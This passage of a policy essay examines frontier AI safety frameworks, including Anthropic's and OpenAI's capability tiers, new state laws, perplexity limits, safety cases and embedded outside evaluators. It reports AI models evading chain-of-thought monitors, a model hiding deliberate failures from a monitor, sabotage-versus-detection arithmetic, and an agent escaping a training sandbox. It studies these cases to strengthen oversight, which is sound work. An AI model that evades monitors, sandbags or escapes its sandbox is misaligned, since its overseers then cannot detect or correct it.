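Anthropic does make it harder for itself to rely quietly on the argument that its marginal risk is small. If it believes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it has to publish a comparison with its competitors, explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report themselves. The company can still go ahead, but outsiders can criticize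 the reasons it publishes.

The older promises were also less firm than they looked. GovAI traces an escape clause to Anthropic's first policy, which allowed weaker restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to cover a much more ordinary event. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protections.

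### The change of May 14, 2025

Eight days before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the list of attackers that its ASL-3 security had to stop. Until then, the only insiders it explicitly excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider a state had compromised.

Anthropic explained that the dangers at this level didn't require protection against either group. For weapons, it worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and it thought a universal jailbreak (one that works on almost any request) was more likely to lead to that than theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so it didn't think they changed the risk much. For AI that could do the work of a junior researcher, it worried mainly that the model itself would commit sabotage, which better protection against theft wouldn't prevent.

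Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, objected that Anthropic had weakened its requirements at the last minute so that it could meet them.

The stated reason is plausible but incomplete. A single employee could steal the weights, and posting them online would give a great many people an unguarded model. The timing is also awkward because Anthropic had an earlier chance to decide that sophisticated insiders didn't matter, when it clarified in October 2024 which attackers ASL-3 covered.

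Karnofsky's account also suggests a practical reason. He says people disagreed about what ASL-3 security was supposed to achieve. Some thought it should stop even skilled technical employees with authorized access from stealing the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time Anthropic had. Others had in mind a lower standard that didn't cover sophisticated insiders. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic probably meets that lower standard even without one of its main security projects, limits on how fast data can leave its systems.

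Anthropic may sincerely have believed that the threats didn't justify the stricter standard. But it also had a deadline it probably couldn't meet. It cited only the threats in its public explanation, so readers couldn't have known how much the deadline mattered.

### Do the new laws reward loose promises?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires AI developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a framework and follow it. The framework has to describe how the company sets thresholds and applies safeguards, but the law doesn't specify how strong the safeguards must be. A company that departs from its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Companies can change their frameworks, but they must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

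New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and follows a similar model, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, regardless of how they had worded their frameworks. The governor's amendments removed that rule.

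Both laws therefore make vague promises safer for companies than specific ones. A company that promises SL4 security before training a certain kind of model and then trains it at SL3 has plainly broken its framework. If it promises "adequate" security instead, a regulator has to show that no reasonable reading of "adequate" fits what the company did.

In one early dispute, for example, a more precisely worded tier would have left less to argue about. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 with GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High for cyberattack, because it hadn't applied the safeguards against misalignment that its framework called for. OpenAI disputed this, saying that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act alone over long periods. The framework mentions that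 ability in its description of the danger, but the list of safeguards next to it includes no such condition.

The incentive is probably weak, though. For a company large enough to fall under SB 53, a $1 million penalty is at most 0.2 percent of yearly revenue, so embarrassment may matter more than the fine. The laws also can't explain most of the vagueness in the top tiers, because much of it is older. OpenAI left its Critical safeguards blank in April 2025, a few weeks after Anthropic dropped its promise to define the next level's tests. California's governor signed SB 53 five months later.

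OpenAI and Anthropic also keep separate documents for legal compliance. If regulators treat those documents as the frameworks the law covers, companies may face no penalty for breaking promises that appear only in their voluntary policies. This gives companies one less reason to keep those policies vague, but it may also make their most ambitious promises the hardest to enforce.

### The case for promising less

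Anthropic could have written weak definitions of ASL-4 and ASL-5, which would have let it keep its numbered levels and appear to honor them. Its decision not to is some evidence of good faith, but it isn't conclusive, because the option it chose also freed it from the expensive requirements.

Karnofsky argues that the old policy was making Anthropic's safety work worse. If the company had found that a model crossed one of the upper thresholds, the policy would have forced it to pause or slow down unilaterally. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think this led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions, but he didn't want to keep working under that pressure. If he is right, requiring strict safeguards at the top tiers can make a company's judgments about thresholds less reliable,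 and people reading the policy wouldn't be able to tell.

He also thinks a goal motivates people only if they believe they can reach it. Because of ASL-3, busy people in many departments worked together on defenses against jailbreaks, which he doubts would have happened otherwise. For ASL-4, staff could either try approaches that were unlikely to work or improve security gradually and hope the requirements didn't apply soon. He compares this to running a 5K, where he runs faster when trying to beat his own record than when trying to set a world record.

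Anthropic replaced the old requirements with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it grades itself on but doesn't treat as commitments. One result so far supports Karnofsky by showing that a company can meet a goal that isn't binding. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, on October 6, 2026 the company met its goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as its bug bounty participants. It had only "moderate confidence" that it would do so by the target date of January 1, 2027. This is a single goal, though, and Anthropic both set it and judged the result.

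Critics who commented on Karnofsky's post were angrier about the original promise than about the new policy. One said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the original policy was binding, and that some had said the company was ready to pause if it couldn't keep out state-backed hackers. He had always thought that level of security was unachievable. He also believes the promise misled people outside the company. Some who argued that the United States had to build powerful AI before China trusted Anthropic's commitment to prevent theft of the weights, so they dismissed his warning that China would steal them.

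This supports Karnofsky's view that Anthropic was right to drop a promise it wasn't going to keep. But it also means a precise requirement can do harm if nobody has checked whether the company can meet it, because other people make plans that depend on the requirement.

GovAI's Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund came to a similar conclusion after a negative first reaction. They saw three options for Anthropic. It could pause as promised and fall behind. It could keep the promise and use the escape clause when the time came, which would tempt it to argue that its own models added little risk even if they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and publish more about its risks. They preferred the last because they think it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause.

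GovAI also worried that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing anything in return. Two months later, Meta dropped its "stop development" promise. The timing fits this concern but doesn't show that Meta was following Anthropic's example.

Karnofsky is less worried about imitators, and hopes that other companies will adopt similar policies. He doesn't believe any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of a document like this. If he's right, companies lose little by admitting that they wouldn't.

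### Telling a constraint from an excuse

If competition is the real obstacle, a company should still be willing to make promises that barely affect its ability to compete. GovAI suggested two for Anthropic: a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals, and a board vote before it releases models above a certain level of ability. Neither would have required SL4 or a long pause. Anthropic didn't include them in version 3.0, though in April 2026 it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

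Competition is also a poor explanation for why OpenAI left the standard for its Critical tier blank, since the halt clause gave the company a reason to write one early. Leaving it blank saves money only if OpenAI expects to choose an easier standard later or not to follow the halt clause strictly. Uncertainty is a more innocent but only partial explanation.

Another test is whether companies support rules that would bind their competitors too. In March 2026, GovAI thought Anthropic was doing less to promote regulation than it should, given its own argument. In November, Amodei proposed federal legislation that included required risk assessments, outside audits and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts*, reports that Amodei wants the government to block new models that reach certain thresholds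 without matching improvements in safety and security. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a similar proposal the same day. Companies would make such proposals if they wanted stronger safeguards but couldn't afford to act alone. But proposing a law commits companies to little, so their positions on particular bills will be better evidence.

Amodei's essay also directly compared what he thinks all companies should do with what Anthropic will do alone. To slow down AI that improves itself, he recommended a period after training in which a company may not use a new frontier model to improve future ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that he suggested 60 to 90 days, but that Anthropic adopted 14. The newspaper saw the difference as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei called the shorter period a small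 first step and said the company might lengthen it.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He compares the race to driving at 90 kilometers an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Amodei is offering to slow down to 85. He supposes that dangerous self-improvement might take six more generations of Claude. Waiting 14 days for each would add 84 days in total, while waiting 60 to 90 days would add about 12 to 18 months.

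The 14-day rule is clear, and an evaluator with access to the company's records could check it. Anthropic was evidently willing to set an exact number for a cheap requirement. But cost can't fully explain the vagueness, because ASL-3 was also specific and required a large security staff.

Anthropic also accepted a bigger setback when it postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect its weights better and improve the model's alignment. During that time it moved more people to security work and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if it wasn't satisfied by January.

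According to Deutscher, Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI had taken a similar step with its next flagship model. If the two delays are about equally long, neither company loses much ground to the other, much as Alder and Birch can both adopt strong security without falling behind if they do it together. Investors didn't seem frightened by the news either. Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, though one morning's price can reflect many other things.

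These delays weaken the claim that competition makes any voluntary slowdown impossible, but they don't show that a company could withstand the much longer pause that Karnofsky thought state-proof security would require. To judge that, outsiders would need to know how much SL4 would cost and how long it would take, and none of the three companies appears to have published an estimate. They would also need to know which stricter versions of the top tiers the companies considered and why they rejected them. If Anthropic's records showed that a 30-day wait would have left it unable to keep up with its competitors, competition would be a good explanation for the 14 days. If they showed that Anthropic never estimated the effect of a 30-day wait, "would rather not" would be a better explanation.

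## What would make the top tiers usable?

Researchers, regulators and the companies themselves have proposed fixes for all five parts of a tier, and someone has already tried a weaker version of most of them. The fixes work best together, because an exact threshold is little use without a test for it, and nobody can sensibly end a halt without a standard for the safeguards.

### Limits that state a probability

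Phrases like "meaningful" help and "severe" harm don't limit how likely the harm can become. In a 2024 paper on risk thresholds, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed that companies state how much risk would be too much. For example, a company might promise that its model won't raise the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people by more than 1 in 1,000. They doubted that anyone could estimate such risks reliably enough to decide each case, so they recommended that companies use the limit to work out a capability threshold and then apply that threshold.

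Suppose 20 groups a year seriously attempt such an attack, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without AI. The chance that any of them succeeds is then about 20 in 100,000 a year. The limit allows an increase of 100 in 100,000, so the total may rise to 120 in 100,000, or 6 in 100,000 for each group. A model therefore reaches the threshold when it makes each group six times as likely to succeed. If 200 groups try, the total may rise only from 200 to 300 in 100,000, so the threshold falls to 1.5 times.

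In Hong and colleagues' trial, the central estimate was that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. If AI helped as much with a whole attack, the models tested would be well below a limit of six times, but the trial couldn't show whether they were above or below a limit of 1.5. An attack takes several steps, though, and if AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.4 at each of five steps, the total would be about 5.4 times, which is close to the higher limit.

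The verdict therefore depends heavily on guesses about how many people try and how many steps they face, which is the main objection to risk limits. But if those guesses are published, an intelligence agency with better information can correct them, whereas nobody outside OpenAI can see what the company assumed when it wrote "meaningful".

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 counts a risk as severe if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. This is a much lower threshold than the thousands of deaths in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI says it also estimates the probability of harm from weapons, cyberattack and loss of control, but it doesn't say what probability it would refuse to accept. A company that published an acceptable chance of mass death would attract criticism, and Koessler and her co-authors think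 regulators should ultimately set the figure.

### Pairing each danger sign with a defense

Siméon Campos and colleagues proposed in 2025 that companies pair a risk indicator, which measures how dangerous a model is, with a control indicator, which measures how well its safeguards work. Companies would decide in advance what level the control indicator must reach when the risk indicator reaches a given level.

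Suppose a model succeeds in 10 percent of attempts to break into a hardened system, and its safeguards let through one harmful request in ten. A harmful request then has a 1 percent chance of leading to a successful attack. If a new model succeeds in 40 percent of attempts, its safeguards must let through no more than one harmful request in 40 to keep the chance at 1 percent. Engineers would know that target before they finished training the new model.

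Meta already gives a simple example that pairs a risk tier with a required result, in which models above its moderate tier must give safe responses 80 percent of the time. Meta could extend this by raising the required rate as models improve.

But indicators only approximate the real danger, and they go out of date, as ExploitBench did for Astra. A company can reduce this problem by replacing a test's questions while keeping its difficulty the same, much as OpenAI did with its newer set of flaws. Somebody still has to judge whether the new questions are as hard as the old ones.

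A test also has to give warning early enough for the company to finish its safeguards. Anthropic's former sixfold margin of effective compute would last almost ten months if effective compute grew ninefold a year (log 6 ÷ log 9 is about 0.82 of a year), but only about five months if it grew ninefold every six months.

Stating the buffer in time avoids this. A company could promise to have its safeguards ready 12 weeks before a model is likely to reach the tier. If progress sped up, the alarm would then go off at a lower level of ability. But someone has to forecast when the model will reach the tier. In its 2026 framework, OpenAI promises "appropriate safety margins" without giving their size. Its example is treating a model as over a threshold when the company can't rule that out, which is prudent but gives engineers no extra time.

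### A limit based on perplexity

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman (November 30, 2026), suggested a measure that doesn't depend on any particular danger. It called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and for requiring a developer to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Downes (2026), a commentary with the same title, quotes both principles.

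The proposed yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model gives a probability to every token that might come next. If it gave probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the tokens that actually came next, then:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose a model gave the right token a probability of 1/2 the first time and 1/8 the second. The product is 1/16, so the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that gave every right token a probability of 1 would score 1. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss.

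Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed the measure a week earlier and published the company's scores back to GPT-3.5. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that the scores show competitors where OpenAI stands, but that the urgent need for shared safety measures matters more.

Perplexity has several advantages as a test. A company can measure it right after pretraining, when the model has learned from large amounts of text but reinforcement learning has not yet made it more useful. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, says perplexity has held up remarkably well while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Companies that agreed on a set of texts could also compare their models directly.

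OpenAI's proposal gives a test but few of the other parts of a tier. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the first threshold depends on whether people can still monitor what models do. The proposal doesn't say where that limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Publishing the scores was a concrete step, so Downes was too harsh in dismissing the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits, but the limit can't stop any company until OpenAI gives it a number.

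#### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered OpenAI's proposal on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He released Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but described three drawbacks. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), explains them in detail.

Kaplan's main objection is that pretraining loss misses everything a model learns afterward. He compared OpenAI's models using Anthropic's internal score for overall ability.

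| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was the more capable model.

He also thinks companies could easily get around the limit by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as strong. A limit on pretraining alone would also push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

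*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives a simple example of gaming a perplexity limit. A company could build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z and gives a probability of zero to any token containing it. A single zero makes the perplexity infinite, so the limit would not restrict the model. An auditor would easily notice this trick, but might find it harder to decide whether an unusual way of splitting words into tokens was gaming or ordinary engineering.

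They also worry that while companies waited, their researchers could keep discovering better training methods without using them on a large model. If the limit were later loosened, or a company broke it, progress could jump as those methods were all put to use at once. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, as long as a reasonable third party judges compliance, because a delay gives people more time even if some of the delayed progress is made up later.

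Pachocki himself had listed several weaknesses, including that a given perplexity doesn't correspond to any specific dangerous ability. This is a serious problem for the top tiers, because a company can't tell from a perplexity score whether its model could replace a weapons specialist or deceive a monitor. Kaplan suggests also tracking a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Those measures are more closely related to the dangers, and perplexity would be more useful as an early alarm alongside them than as a threshold by itself.

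### Describing the attacker, and the next tier

If a company describes the attacker its safeguards must stop, its engineers have a target and can choose how to meet it. RAND, for example, defines the attacker at SL4 by the number of people, their time and their budget, so a company can hire a team to imitate part of such an operation.

The weakness is that the company can change its description of the attacker, as Anthropic did just before it activated ASL-3. A notice period would make this harder. For instance, a company could promise to wait six months after publishing a description of a weaker attacker before using it. The company could still correct a mistake, but it couldn't lower the standard for a model that was nearly ready.

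If companies had to describe the next tier before reaching it, they would have to fill blanks like the one in OpenAI's Critical tier. Anthropic made a narrow promise of this kind and later dropped it. According to METR's survey, Magic, a developer of coding models, had promised to develop detailed tests for a frontier model's dangers before releasing one. Both promises covered tests but not safeguards, and either company could withdraw its promise at any time.

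#### The EU's version of the duty

Companies would find it harder to withdraw quietly from the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, because they use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code requires them to define measurable tiers for each serious risk they identify, including one tier the model hasn't reached. The tiers must describe what the model can do, and may also describe what it tends to do or include estimates of the risk.

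The Code requires measurable tiers, and OpenAI has set three each for cyberattack, CBRN weapons and loss of control. For cyberattack and biological weapons, Tier 3 repeats the wording of the Critical thresholds almost exactly, so OpenAI still hasn't said how many systems count as "many hardened real-world critical systems".

If a model that meets the Critical threshold for cyberattack also meets Tier 3, which has the same wording, OpenAI has no higher cyber tier that Astra hasn't reached. To satisfy the Code for Astra, OpenAI would apparently have to write a Tier 4, which the May framework lacks. A duty to look ahead should work this way, because the company would have to describe a worse danger just as it reached the last one it had described.

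OpenAI's tiers for loss of control are new, and it calls most of them exploratory. At Tier 2, a model does the work of an expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its chain of thought. Astra already fits part of that description, because when told to, it could hide most of its deliberate failures from such a monitor. At Tier 3, a model surpasses the best human experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer reliably "detect or rule out evasion of human control".

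Tier 3 is almost impossible to confirm by watching a model in ordinary use, because monitoring no longer works on a model that has reached it. OpenAI would have to test for Tier 3 the way it tested Astra, by telling the model to evade its monitors and counting how often it succeeded. That test would work only if the model used its full ability.

OpenAI names harmful manipulation as one of its four main risks but doesn't define any tiers for it. It argues that monitoring after release suits this risk better than testing beforehand. That may well be true of influence campaigns, but having no tiers fits poorly with a Code that asks for them for each identified risk.

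The framework also doesn't assign safeguards to its tiers. OpenAI promises to tailor its measures to each model, and not to release one whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level. A duty to describe the next threshold has made more thresholds public, but it will also need to cover safeguards if engineers are to know what to build.

### Safety cases with a pass mark

A safety case can replace a phrase like "sufficiently minimize" with claims that a reviewer can examine one by one. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both favor safety cases for at least some models. Neither has stated how strong the evidence for each claim must be, so a weak case could satisfy the requirement.

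The structure of a safety argument affects how much evidence it needs. If the argument works only when five independent claims are all true, and the company is 95 percent sure of each, it should be only about 77 percent sure of the conclusion (0.95⁵). If any one of three independent safeguards would prevent a disaster, and each fails 10 percent of the time, all three fail together only once in 1,000 times. Real safeguards are rarely this independent, because a jailbreak that gets past a model's refusals may also get past the classifier that checks its answers. A useful standard would therefore set a numerical threshold for the whole argument and require the company to test its safeguards together.

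It should also state the conditions under which its argument might no longer hold. OpenAI already asks staff, in its 2026 framework, to record such conditions when they are foreseeable. A case that relies on reading a model's chain of thought could stop being valid if monitors catch fewer than, say, 90 percent of planted deceptions. The limit on lost monitoring that OpenAI has promised but not specified would fit naturally here.

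Larsen and colleagues point out that a promise to write a viable safety case is easier to game than a limit on perplexity, because the company can argue for whatever conclusion it wants. Stating the evidence in advance limits this somewhat, and an outside reviewer can limit it further. Even then, the public may get a misleading summary.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an example from Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", which put the company below its own threshold. In the private version, the central estimate was just below two, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. That wording was also defensible,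 but it would not have put the company below the threshold.

### A halt that outsiders can judge

In METR's December 2025 survey, eight of twelve companies had conditions for halting development and nine had conditions for halting release. Meta, one of the eight, has since dropped its promise to "stop development". OpenAI's halt clause for Critical models still applies by default, but the Astra case showed that it leaves a lot unspecified.

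A better clause would apply as soon as the company couldn't rule out that a model had crossed the threshold. It would list the kinds of training that must stop, exempt specific safety work, and require someone outside the company to confirm that the safeguards met the standard before the halted training resumed. Even without such a clause, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped a training sandbox, and said this had "a real competitive cost". This is the main objection to any automatic halt, especially one that false alarms could set off.

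Outside evaluators would help with a different problem, the pressure Karnofsky felt to find that models hadn't crossed a threshold. People who don't own shares in the company or work toward its launches should feel less of that pressure.

#### The assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outsiders need to see more than the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Some dangers also depend on how a company uses and monitors a model internally, which outsiders can't see through a public product.

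On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff had begun to receive "employee-like" access. The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) says the six staff members can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. They also have company hardware and a place to work. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

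A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms differ. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their own alignment or their successors'. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an unpaid six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests.

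| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | Training, evaluations and internal use, under agreed rules | A few models and their raw reasoning, selected tests, past transcripts and safety case documents |
| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require some redactions | Public reports, with the right to explain the limits of the work | OpenAI can request redactions, and nothing about internal-only models may appear |

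Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and also approves the staff who take part. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. It can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is especially limiting for the top tiers, because OpenAI's Critical requirements begin during development, when a model is still internal. If such a model looked dangerous, the committee would learn of it from Transluce but the public would not.

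On September 12, Altman promised "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as apparently much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it falls short of the pledge, but welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to do this. Transluce expects broader access in a follow-up in early 2027, although the two sides haven't settled the details.

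Under the published terms, assessors can investigate and publish, but only the company can decide that a model has reached a tier. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei has proposed that the law require embedded evaluators with employee-like access. That would protect their access, but a law would have to go further to let them stop a training run.

#### What METR could establish

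METR's study of research speed at Anthropic, summarized in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), is the best trial so far of outsiders judging a top-tier threshold. METR spent more than eleven weeks on it with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held about 15 interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use.

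One estimate put the growth in Anthropic's scores on a broad index of abilities since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, but called this judgment substantially uncertain.

Even with privileged access, outsiders couldn't say with confidence whether progress had doubled. But they gave the public a range and a reason for it, which is more informative than the phrase "not yet by a factor of 2".

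Readers still can't check most of the reasoning. METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information that might help other developers move faster. METR was free to share its overall conclusions and to say when they depended on hidden evidence. A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's judgment without making the evidence public. If the two evaluators disagreed, the company could treat the model as over the threshold until they resolved the dispute.

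### A complete tier for automated research

The table below illustrates all five parts for AI that speeds up AI research, and is not any company's policy. Existing thresholds for this capability rely on forecasts or on estimates of how fast progress would have been without AI.

| Part | Illustrative entry | What rests on judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Over 12 months, the company's models improve at least twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, whatever the cause | Why the limit is two, and why it uses those months |
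| Test | Outside evaluators estimate the pace every quarter, using measures and methods fixed a year earlier. The tier applies if the top of their 95 percent interval reaches two. A central estimate of 1.5 triggers preparation | Which measures reflect real research ability |
| Safeguards | Security that stops RAND's SL4 attacker. Monitoring of every task in which a model could change weights, training code or safety tests. No use of a new model to build its successor for 60 days | Whether these cover the most likely disasters, and whether 60 days is enough |
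| Standard of sufficiency | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 sensitive tasks involve serious sabotage, and monitors miss fewer than 1 in 100 simulated attempts, both with 95 percent confidence. Testers who imitate the attacker fail to steal the weights | What counts as serious sabotage, and how closely the simulations resemble real use |
| Decision rule | Training of more capable models stops when the tier applies. Listed safety work continues. Training restarts after the evaluators publish their agreement that the safeguards meet the standard | The evaluators' verdict, and which safety work belongs on the list |

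The threshold counts any speedup, whatever its cause, so the company doesn't have to estimate how fast it would have moved without AI. The drawback is that a company could reach the tier just by buying a lot of chips, but that seems acceptable if the concern is how quickly new dangers arrive.

Under this test, Anthropic would be in the tier now, because the top of METR's interval was 2.8. If the rule instead required proof of a crossing, the bottom of the interval would have to be at least two. It was 1.5, so Anthropic would be well outside the tier. The choice between these rules matters more than the difference between an estimate of 1.9 and one of 2.0. The choice of measure matters too, and a company that could make it afterward could probably determine which tier it was in. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores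 were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

#### Checking the sufficiency figures

The standard of sufficiency is less strict than its individual figures make it look. If a model sabotages 1 task in 10,000 and monitors miss 1 attempt in 100, one task in a million ends in undetected sabotage. A company whose models carry out 50,000 sensitive tasks a day could then meet the standard while suffering one such act every 20 days.

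The company could demand better test results, but cutting the number of sensitive tasks might be easier. At 500 tasks a day, the same rates would allow one unnoticed act of sabotage in about five and a half years. This assumes that monitors catch real sabotage as often as they catch simulated attempts. They may do worse, because a model trying to avoid them would choose when to act.

The company would need about 30,000 tasks without any sabotage, and about 300 simulated sabotage attempts with none missed. Testing at this scale is feasible, since OpenAI's test of Astra covered 54,218 coding tasks. Astra would have passed the standard if none of the monitor's 34 flags counted as serious sabotage, but failed by a wide margin, at about 6 in 10,000, if all of them did. The company would therefore have to define serious sabotage before the test, ideally with examples, and let the evaluators classify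 each case.

#### The price of the security entry

The security requirement is likely to be the most burdensome part. If Karnofsky is right about what it takes to keep out state-backed hackers, a company that adopted this tier today might have to stop training more capable models for a long time, possibly years, while its competitors continued.

A company could instead write its security requirement for a weaker attacker, such as a well-funded criminal group, and say publicly that a determined state could probably steal the model. Evaluators could still test that requirement, and governments would know that the company had left defense against states to them.
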